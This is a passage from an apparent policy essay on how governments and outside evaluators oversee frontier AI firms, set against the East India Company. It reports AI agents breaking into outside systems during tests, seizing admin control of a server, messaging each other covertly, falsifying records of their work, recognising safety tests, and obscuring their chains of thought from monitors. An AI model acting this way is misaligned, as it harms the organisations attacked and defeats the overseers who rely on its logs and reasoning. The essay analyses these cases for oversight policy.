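Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Six METR staff received company laptops, desks, and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without permission. Anthropic may remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material, and some details of how its models are built, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

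Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. This gap is the information asymmetry between principal and agent. Two METR reviews of the risk report that Anthropic published in August show what effect access can have on it.

METR worked on older terms for its review of 20 October, which covered misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that they relied solely on the company's internal version of the report, and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It did not, and it made no redactions. Even so, much like the directors in London reading a dispatch from Bengal, METR could look for gaps and contradictions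 in the account but had nothing to compare it with.

For the later review, on the automation of AI research, Anthropic also supplied extensive private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. With more than the firm's own report to go on, METR publicly reached a less reassuring conclusion than Anthropic had. This single case cannot prove that access made the difference, since the two reviews covered different subjects. METR published its review on 5 November, 113 days after the date it assessed.

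Anthropic does not give all its evaluators these terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without approval. Those in the bottom tier, including SecureBio, which works on biological risks, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

Accenture, a consulting company, is also working with Anthropic as an evaluator, through Accenture's AI business, Faculty. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies have had a joint business group since December 2025. Anthropic's criteria require that an evaluator hold no equity in the firm and not depend on it. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators has argued for a stricter test, under which an embedded evaluator would have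 no other significant business with the laboratory it assesses. Accenture would fail that test because of the joint business group.

OpenAI announced its programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, the day California sued. It had signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which are supposed to do quite different things.

METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run. Mother Jones pointed out in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds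 Good Evaluators* (2026) that this seems a lot like contract work, which is fair.

Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists what they will examine: whether training rewards models for undermining the controls on them, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

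OpenAI also largely controls whom Apollo can talk to. It approves employees for interviews in advance, and the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

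Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, is the most explicit about the limits of its access. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, due to begin in early December 2026, to review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. Its staff will see a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, but they may not publish results about internal-only models. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

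That restriction applies to the models outsiders know least about. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce's published terms do not provide for any government to receive them. After 1773, by contrast, British ministers could at least read the Company's letters from India.

The evaluator METR is working inside Anthropic on terms fairly close to what Amodei promised, while OpenAI has agreed to something well short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's voluntary programme but says it breaks the commitment. Korbak, one of the dismissed employees, thinks OpenAI wants to retreat quietly from the promise. A follow-up with Transluce, planned for early 2027 with broader access, will give some evidence of whether OpenAI is moving closer to its promise.

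Even a government with full access to an AI firm would have a great deal of material to review. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit had six days at OpenAI's offices. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to the practice of stationing government examiners permanently inside large banks. The access is similar, but the authority is not. Bank examiners report to a public supervisor that can impose penalties or restrict the bank's business, whereas METR reports to its readers and is inside Anthropic by invitation. At present, the outsiders with the best view of the firms have no power to direct them. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that banking supervision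 also began by agreement among the banks and became law only later, so the AI arrangements could develop in the same way.

In the table, "directly" means that officials, or experts they appoint, examine a model themselves.

| Channel | What it shows | When | Who writes the account | How the state sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests by the UK institute and CAISI | Models that firms agree to lend | Often before release | Government testers | Directly |
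| European Commission evaluations | A model, and possibly its source code | When documents are not enough, or to investigate a serious risk | The Commission or its experts | Directly |
| Reports and frameworks under the EU Code | The firm's assessment of its models and procedures | On release and after material changes | The firm | Firm's own account |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act risk summaries | Risks from internal use | Normally every three months; New York from 2027 | The firm | Firm's own account |
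| Incident reports | Incidents the firm has noticed and considers reportable | 24 hours to 15 days after it notices | The firm | Firm's own account |
| FTC orders and state subpoenas | Answers and documents that investigators demand | Weeks or months after the demand | The firm, under legal compulsion | Firm's own account, with original documents |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever an employee knows and dares to report | At any time | The employee | Insider's account |
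| White House accord | Nothing beyond what auditors publish | No fixed date | Auditors the firm chooses | Published reports only |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, staff and safety practices | Since October 2026 | METR, with limited redactions | Published reports only |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Selected models, tests, training records and staff | Pilots agreed in November 2026 | The assessors, after redactions | Published reports only |

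## Does the opacity of technical work put governments in the position of London?

Governments could have much better access to AI firms and still not understand what the firms are doing. A firm may keep its work secret. Officials may have the documents but lack the expertise to judge them. Or the firm may be unable to explain its models because its developers do not fully understand them. Jenna Burrell drew much the same distinction in a 2016 paper on algorithms that classify and rank people. Governments can end secrecy by law and hire experts, but neither step would explain what nobody yet understands about the models.

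### Secrecy and internal deployment

Firms can most easily maintain secrecy about models they do not sell. Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. Firms use these systems for work such as writing code or designing experiments. Internal systems may be riskier than the public versions, because firms often give their researchers models that comply with any request, and may let internal systems read private code or start training runs.

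When a firm releases a model, users complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it. A model kept inside the firm gets none of this scrutiny, so regulators learn of it only if the firm or one of its employees tells them. Kwon and Casper argue that this creates a circular problem for regulators. A regulator normally establishes that the law covers an activity, then demands documents, checks compliance and enforces the rules. But whether the law covers an internal model depends on how much computing power went into it, what it can do and how the firm uses it, and the regulator cannot demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies.

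Their clearest example is the federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would let officials request code and model weights only from developers they had already identified. The bill would also ban firms that do not comply from deploying models, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the firm. A company could therefore break the law for years with a model it never released, and officials would probably not find out unless an employee told them. From 2027, New York's register of developers will show officials which firms to ask, but not which models those firms have.

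Internal models also change constantly. Kwon and Casper imagine a firm that assesses a system in January, then retrains it a little every day in February and gives it new tools. Each change may be too small to count as material under the firm's own definition, yet by March the system could be quite different from the one it assessed.

This circularity is probably less of a problem in practice than in theory. Few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and officials know who most of them are. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, knew where to send his subpoena. Knowing what to ask for is harder, but a law can get round this by requiring whole classes of information in advance. The Regulating Act of 1773 did this, so ministers did not have to guess what was in the directors' letters from India before asking for them.

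Kwon and Casper suggest a modern equivalent, in which a firm's duties would begin once a model had used a set amount of computing power inside the company. Officials could check this threshold more easily than a rule based on what the model was doing, but it might cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones. AI firms have real trade secrets to protect, as do banks and drug companies, whose regulators see a good deal of confidential material.

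On secrecy, then, governments today resemble British ministers before 1773 more than they resemble the Company's directors. The directors already had the right to see their servants' records. Their problem was that the servants wrote those records themselves.

### Who can judge the documents?

Britain and the United States have opposite weaknesses here. According to Mint's opinion column *AI oversight*, Britain's AI Security Institute received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, while its American counterpart has a budget of $10 million. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

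The money seems to have bought expertise. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has attracted leading technical staff even though it pays less than the private sector. Its pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities.

But most of the leading firms are American, and the institute's experts cannot test a model without access to it. In September the institute disclosed that Anthropic was not giving any organisation outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model. There were also reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the American government had reviewed them. In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was confident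 that this would continue, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express. The institute therefore depends on the goodwill of both the firms and a foreign government.

The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that AI progress has outpaced several practices used to oversee frontier systems, especially now that risks arise during development. The institute wants to help write technical standards but is not asking for the power to impose them.

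Other parts of government know less. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) argue that governments have little ability to scrutinise the AI systems they use in diplomacy and need more expertise of their own. They screened almost 80,000 research records and found only twelve relevant papers.

A government could get expertise from outside evaluators, but someone has to pay them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that money was the main problem and that evaluators needed a viable business model. If the evaluators are paid by the firms they assess, they depend on those firms.

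The directors of the East India Company were better placed to judge what they were told than most governments are now. Many of them had lived in India, and their main problem was the volume of dispatches. A man who had spent ten years in Bengal could probably still judge a letter about land revenue years after he came home, whereas knowledge of AI models goes out of date within a year or two. A government has to keep recruiting people who have worked on recent models, but £66 million a year is a small sum for a large state.

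### Models that nobody fully understands

Programmers write ordinary software line by line and can usually find the line that caused a fault. AI developers instead write a training procedure that adjusts a huge set of numbers until the model performs well. Nobody chooses the individual numbers, and researchers cannot yet use them to predict everything the model will do.

In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schliesser defines this sort of opacity as the inability to follow the steps from a known input to a useful output in time for whoever has to make a decision. The time limit connects opacity with delay. If researchers need six months to work out why a model misbehaved, and the firm plans to release it next week, the model is opaque for the purposes of that decision, even if the researchers would eventually find the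 answer. The six months are part of the time needed to decide, which was also the part of London's response time that steamers and cables could not shorten.

Developers can partly get around the problem. Many recent models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. People or other AI models can read this text, called a chain of thought, for signs of misconduct. Monitorability is how much such checks can reveal about what a model is doing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the chain of thought can be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and answers.

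The method has always had gaps. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called it promising but imperfect, and warned that it might be fragile. (Korbak and Balesni were among the employees OpenAI dismissed in October 2026.) Anthropic had found gaps in April 2025, when its researchers put hints in test questions and checked whether models mentioned a hint that had changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to the Brazilian article *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (Exame, 2026).

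A chain of thought resembles a dispatch from Calcutta in that the supervisor reads an account written by the party being supervised. But a Company servant wrote to London after deciding what to do, and could easily leave out his real reasons. A model's written reasoning is partly a working document, because the text goes back into the model and helps to produce the next step. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented the models' difficulty controlling this text as reassuring. On that evidence, the models' reasoning was probably a more candid source than most of what the directors received.

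By September OpenAI was less reassuring. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published the day the company released GPT-6 Astra, states that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. The detailed safety document published with the model calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

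OpenAI added that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. In its broader tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Astra may therefore behave better than Sol but be harder to check. That would be awkward, because the case for trusting a model rests partly on the checks.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will keep getting harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. It bases this on measurements of how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how well they control what they do write, though it describes both measures as imperfect.

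Astra's design has caused a separate argument. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) reports that part of the model uses a more efficient method in which some of the intermediate processing never appears as text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and his colleagues replied that they had limited their use of the method to keep the reasoning legible. Several critics worried less about Astra than about other firms taking the method further.

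On this third problem, the firm's own executives are in London's position. They rely on what a model writes and does, much as the directors relied on their servants, and the government is one step further away. The executives are worse off than the directors in one respect. Napier knew why he was marching on Hyderabad and could have explained his reasons to London in an honest letter. An honest AI firm could give a regulator everything it has, and the regulator could still be unsure how a model would behave.

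Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that delegation works because the principal can monitor the agent and withdraw its powers, but that a far more capable agent might come to understand the principal better than the principal understood it. He is writing about a possible future superintelligence, not about Astra. The Company's directors never faced anything similar, since they and their servants were much the same kind of people, and many directors had once been servants.

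Research is the obvious remedy, but it takes time. On 22 November 2026 Pachocki proposed that AI firms agree on limits to their models' capabilities and stay within them until researchers reached a definite milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea. Do Rosario (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* that Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it might take effect.

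### What disclosure can cure

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that governments can solve the problem of opacity in simple systems by making firms disclose more, but not in the most capable systems, where secrecy is only part of the problem. The paper rates six arrangements for overseeing technology on six qualities, including accountability and whether an outside body could correct or halt the system, and then identifies six types of opacity.

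| Type of opacity | Cause | Rost's example | Does disclosure cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | A firm withholds information that reviewers could understand | Software that advises American judges on sentencing | Yes |
| Complexity | There is too much for reviewers to examine | More than 1,250 medical devices that use AI | Partly |
| Regulatory | Technical bodies turn legal principles into engineering standards | The EU AI Act | Partly |
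| Epistemic | Inspectors have nothing physical to measure | Nuclear inspection as a model for AI | No |
| Adversarial | The system responds differently when under test | Britain's AI Security Institute | No |
| Self-referential | The firm sets, runs and judges its own checks | Voluntary commitments by AI firms | No |

The sentencing software COMPAS estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime, and does little better than untrained volunteers. Its method is a trade secret, but any competent statistician could assess it if a court ordered the company to disclose it. Disclosure might not be enough to assess the most capable AI models. Rost cites research in which they recognised safety tests with an accuracy approaching 80%, so an evaluator with a model's weights and training records might still not know how it would behave outside a test.

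His argument is weakest on self-referential opacity. When a firm checks itself, the problem is the lack of an independent overseer, as he acknowledges. The same would be true of a chemical company that inspected its own plant, however simple the chemistry. A law can provide an overseer, and the European Commission's powers over general-purpose models, in force since August 2026, are a start.

Rost is also inconsistent about where disclosure stops working. In one passage he puts the boundary between systems that respond to oversight and those that do not, which implies that disclosure can cure epistemic opacity, but he says in his summary that disclosure does not cure it. The summary seems right, because testers can show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot prove that it lacks one, whereas nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges.

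He may underestimate what disclosure can do about adversarial opacity. A model can recognise a test without cheating on it, and outsiders could look at how it behaves in ordinary use. Exame describes an OpenAI study of six models that sometimes wrote that they might be under evaluation. They did so in 57% to 84% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, but in only 5% to 24% of the real coding sessions that OpenAI examined. An outsider with both sets of records could check whether the models also behaved differently. This would not solve the problem, but it would make the test results easier to interpret.

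California's dispute with OpenAI also counts somewhat against Rost's theory. He says the theory would be in doubt if a highly capable system turned out to be opaque mainly because its owner withheld information, and Bonta's complaint is largely that OpenAI did this. Rost could correctly reply that one firm may present several types of opacity at once, but that makes his theory difficult to disprove.

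He acknowledges other limits to the study. He made all the ratings himself, using his own framework, and six cases are too few to establish a cause. The most capable systems in his sample also have some of the weakest oversight arrangements. Leaving out nuclear inspection, which he uses only as an analogy, he rated three qualities as strained or failing for sentencing software, one for medical devices, three for the EU Act, four for the British institute and six for the voluntary commitments. Much of the pattern disappears without the voluntary commitments. He grants that ordering the cases by the age of their institutions would fit about as well, because the American agency that oversees medical devices has been a regulator since 1906 and the voluntary commitments date from 2023.

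As he observes, a regulator can order a firm to switch off a system without knowing how it works, just as the directors could recall Ellenborough without knowing everything that had happened in Sind. Opacity makes it harder to decide when to give such an order, but the regulator can still give it.

### Advantages that London lacked

The directors usually had a single account of events, which also gave the servant's reasons for them. Computers can record an AI agent's actions separately from any explanation it gives. OpenAI says it monitors full records of its most capable models' work inside the company, including their reasoning, and all of Astra's tool use outside the company. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' reasoning was one of the few ways investigators could reconstruct the July attack on Hugging Face.

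Developers can also repeat an event. OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The directors could not test whether a different general would also have marched on Hyderabad in the winter of 1842.

These records are the best reply to the claim that AI has left governments as ignorant as London was, but fuller records do not always help. In a simulated exercise by the British institute, one OpenAI model checked records of another breaking the rules. Exame reports that the monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the other model's full reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain the result, and other researchers have found cases in which reading the reasoning helped. A plausible explanation may have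 distracted the monitor from what the actions showed, a danger that readers of Napier's dispatches also faced.

The firm also owns the records. While working on Astra, the institute had to accept a temporary request from OpenAI to process the full reasoning using only the company's own models. The institute says this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. Unless a law or contract gives officials access, logs help a firm supervise its AI agents more than they help a government supervise the firm. Kwon and Casper suggest requiring firms to keep records that regulators could audit, but regulators would need staff who could interpret them.

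Outsiders can test a released model without permission, and thousands of people do. They can also find traces that AI agents leave on other people's computers. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) mentions independent researchers who discovered that OpenAI's AI agents had attacked RubyGems, a software service, months earlier. The public in London could not examine Bengal this way. But outsiders cannot test a model that stays inside the firm, and they may never notice it unless it affects other people's systems.

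Employees can see internal models, but the law protects only some of those who speak out. California's SB 53 covers staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who found a problem while doing other work might not be protected. The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates on how they are investigating a complaint. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin sees signs of large majorities in the new Congress for protecting AI whistleblowers and requiring firms to report incidents, though neither measure is law yet. Whistleblowing works well against secrecy, as it did when the merchants at Surat reported William Lesk, but employees cannot reveal what nobody at the firm understands.

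Rival firms have the expertise that many governments lack, and a commercial reason to look for each other's faults. Anthropic and OpenAI evaluated each other's models in a 2025 pilot. The Company's directors had less such help, because its charter gave it a monopoly of English trade with Asia. But Kwon and Casper point out that competitors, like other outsiders, can scrutinise only what a firm releases. Competition can also make models more opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned Pachocki that other firms might adopt less legible designs even if OpenAI went no further. If a less legible design makes a model cheaper to run, firms have a strong reason to adopt it.

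## How long after an AI incident do the firm and the government find out?

Records of an AI agent's actions are useful only once somebody reads them. In 2026 the public learned that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had got into other organisations' computers during the firms' tests. For at least some of these cases, the known dates show how long the firm took to notice and how long it then took to tell a government.

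| Case (2026) | Event | The firm discovers it | A government hears | The public hears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal in Australia | 19 June | August, by the 12th | 10 September | 24 September |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, from Hugging Face; from OpenAI, unknown | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI |
| Anthropic, three organisations | April onwards | 23–24 July | Unknown | 30 July |
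| Google, three companies | May | Unknown | Unknown | By late September |

The Medicare dates are in Australian time, which puts OpenAI's notice 83 days after the break-in. Counting from the Californian date of the break-in, 18 June, gives 84 days because it mixes two time zones.

| Case | Event to discovery by the firm | Discovery to government notice | Event to government notice | Event to public disclosure |
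|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare | 43–54 days | 29–40 days | 83 days | 97 days |
| Hugging Face, from 11 July | 9 days | Unknown | At most 5 days, through Hugging Face | 5 days, or 10 until OpenAI came forward |
| Anthropic's earliest case | 84–114 days | Unknown | Unknown | 91–120 days |
| Google | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | At most about 5 months |

The Google row is based on two sentences in bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian report on the Medicare case. The report calls the Google incident the first known of its kind, but Anthropic's earliest incident happened a month before it.

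### The Medicare portal

On 23 November the Australian government gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the Medicare case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct events almost hour by hour. In an internal test, OpenAI had set an AI agent to research medical spending without the safeguards the company puts on its public models. The agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from another Australian health agency. Then, between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, it got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where researchers look up aggregate figures from the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved health statistics and the names of internal files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

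Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia, the agency that runs the website, noticed the break-in at the time. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face break-in led the company to go back through billions of old training and test runs. Its security team had documented the Medicare case by 12 August, but the company did not tell the Australian government for at least another 29 days. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

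OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later flew to Sydney to answer questions from a parliamentary committee on AI. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the organisations affected, but had learned that it was better to tell people early, even with partial information.

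When Services Australia staff tested the portal in September, the weakness that the AI agent had used was still there. OpenAI had known about this way into the website for about a month before the government did. Anyone else who found it during that month could have used it.

OpenAI sent its notice to a mailbox where the public reports security flaws. It arrived at 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, and nobody at the agency saw it until a routine check on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later. Staff began testing the claim on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday. That evening they told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, and took the portal offline. The responsible minister's advisers heard on Thursday, and the prime minister's office on Saturday 19 September, nine days after the email arrived.

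Australia's AI Safety Institute, which the government had launched earlier in the year, also heard about the incident that Saturday. A member of the minister's staff had texted Services Australia to ask whether it had involved the institute, and the agency had not. The staffer suggested informing the institute on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

The public found out five days later, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the break-in while attending the United Nations General Assembly in New York. He said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). His own officials had not hurried to publish either. On 18 September the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI to say nothing in public without mutual agreement. A submission to the minister that day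 called the incident "low impact", which still seems a fair description of the damage.

The first public account was incomplete. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that the AI agent's dealings with three other Australian websites had been "entirely normal" and had involved only public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. By the time of the hearing in Sydney, OpenAI had confirmed that its AI agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites.

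At the hearing, Kwon also agreed with a suggestion that the Medicare break-in "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email. Albanese had already asked investigators to find out why the government's own systems missed it. Ministers are now considering a law requiring firms to report AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI told the committee it would welcome.

### Hugging Face

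OpenAI had far more warning of the break-in at Hugging Face. According to its technical report of 26 August, AI agents in training began leaving messages for one another in May on an internal server that they were meant to use only for fetching software. OpenAI says an internal team saw some of this activity late that month, and also saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to a test of the models' hacking ability and decided the test could continue.

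On 5 July, after the server failed under the load, staff discovered that AI agents had taken administrator-level control of it. Staff took the server offline, built a replacement and blocked the routes the agents had used. But the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know how significant the messages were, and similar tests resumed on 7 July. AI agents were back on the internet on 8 July, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face. By then, two weeks had passed since the June alarm and six days since OpenAI found the compromised server.

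Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The warnings look clearer now than they would have at the time, because staff knew that AI agents were misusing a server inside the company, but not that the agents would attack another. Even so, people at OpenAI had seen the messages and the forbidden internet access more than six weeks before the break-in, and the information did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests permanently.

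Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, using AI to sort through its security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, said that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack and that the company did not know whose model was behind it. The company said it had told law enforcement, but not when. The intruders had moved through its systems over a weekend, and the company said it had improved its alerts so that a serious one would reach somebody within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

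The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July another alarm alerted OpenAI to activity on its own systems, and about five and a half hours later staff began shutting the tests down. During the cleanup on 20 July, they found login credentials for Hugging Face among the AI agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had stolen them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned from this reply that it was responsible.

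Two people told Reuters that OpenAI had realised its agent was responsible earlier, on 16 July, when it read Hugging Face's post, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. OpenAI replied that the Reuters report contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them. If the earlier date is right, OpenAI took five days to notice instead of nine, and then another four to tell Hugging Face.

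The independent investigation cannot settle when OpenAI learned of its role, so that date comes mainly from OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied what the AI agents did, mostly between 7 and 13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's own investigation, and they did not see its report before publication. They were not paid, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public.

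Their report helps explain why the attack was hard to spot. The test had launched tens of thousands of AI agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Some agents had also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own work, and the investigators found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. That share is modest, but it means a firm can't fully rely on its logs to show what its AI agents did.

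American law enforcement knew of the attack by 16 July, apparently before OpenAI knew that its AI agents were behind it. It is not known when OpenAI first told a government about its involvement. On 31 July, ten days after the company's public announcement, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to Sam Altman to ask for a briefing. Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena in late August.

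OpenAI may not have been required to report the break-in to anyone. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) doubt that it clearly met California's definition of a critical safety incident, which New York and Illinois share. They also object that a firm often cannot tell whether an incident meets this definition without the kind of investigation a report is meant to start. They propose that firms instead report unexpected events that change what is known about the risks, with a short notice first and the details later. Kwon reached much the same conclusion about partial information after the Medicare case.

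Hugging Face's post shows why a short notice can be worth sending. It did not name the attacker and left several questions open, but it appeared within days, and OpenAI's staff could compare the incident with what they were finding on their own systems.

### Anthropic goes through its files

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, Anthropic began its review on 23 July, had found all three cases by the 24th and notified the organisations on the 27th. It published its account on the 30th.

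Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic went through 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The three cases involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. An employee who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six. Anthropic held the evidence of the April case for at least about three months before looking for it, then searched the whole set in two days at most.

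The State of AI, a news site, says that Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three affected organisations, and that neither had detected the activity. Including Services Australia, three victims missed a break-in and one, Hugging Face, caught it. Hugging Face is a technology company that was already using AI to watch its systems, so most organisations would probably do worse.

### Which link failed

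The lower link, between the firm and its AI agents, failed in the Medicare, Hugging Face and Anthropic cases. The agents did something the firm had not intended, and the firm did not find out in time to stop them. An order to stop would have reached the agents almost at once, as one did at OpenAI on 19 July, but nobody knew one was needed.

Communication between the firm and the government failed most clearly in the Medicare incident. The prime minister's office heard about the break-in 92 days after it happened. OpenAI was unaware of the problem for the first 43 to 54 days, then knew for 29 to 40 days before telling Australia. The news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office from elsewhere in the Australian government.

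A reporting deadline could have shortened only the 29 to 40 days OpenAI took to report the break-in. It was up to the government to shorten its own nine-day delay, though a notice to the right office would have helped. A message to a public mailbox was a poor way for OpenAI to report a break-in at a government agency, but Services Australia also took five days to establish that the message was true.

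Australia responded late because it did not know about the incident for twelve weeks. Once it knew, it could reach the firm quickly. The Australian Signals Directorate contacted OpenAI's Australian staff the day after it learned of the incident, and by that weekend Services Australia was holding several discussions with the company.

Government testers can avoid this kind of delay when they find the problems themselves. When CAISI discovered the flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, the government knew before OpenAI did. But a government test shows only what happens in that test, and the 2026 break-ins happened in tests the firms were running.

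### Compared with news from India

Official news of Napier's victory at Miani first reached London 53 days after the battle. OpenAI took about as long to learn what its AI agent had done in Australia, and the Australian government took a month longer. Anthropic's earliest case stayed hidden for longer still, but for less than the eight months the Company's directors waited to hear of Clive's grant in Bengal. The nine days at Hugging Face were much shorter than the time news from India could have taken to reach London before the telegraph.

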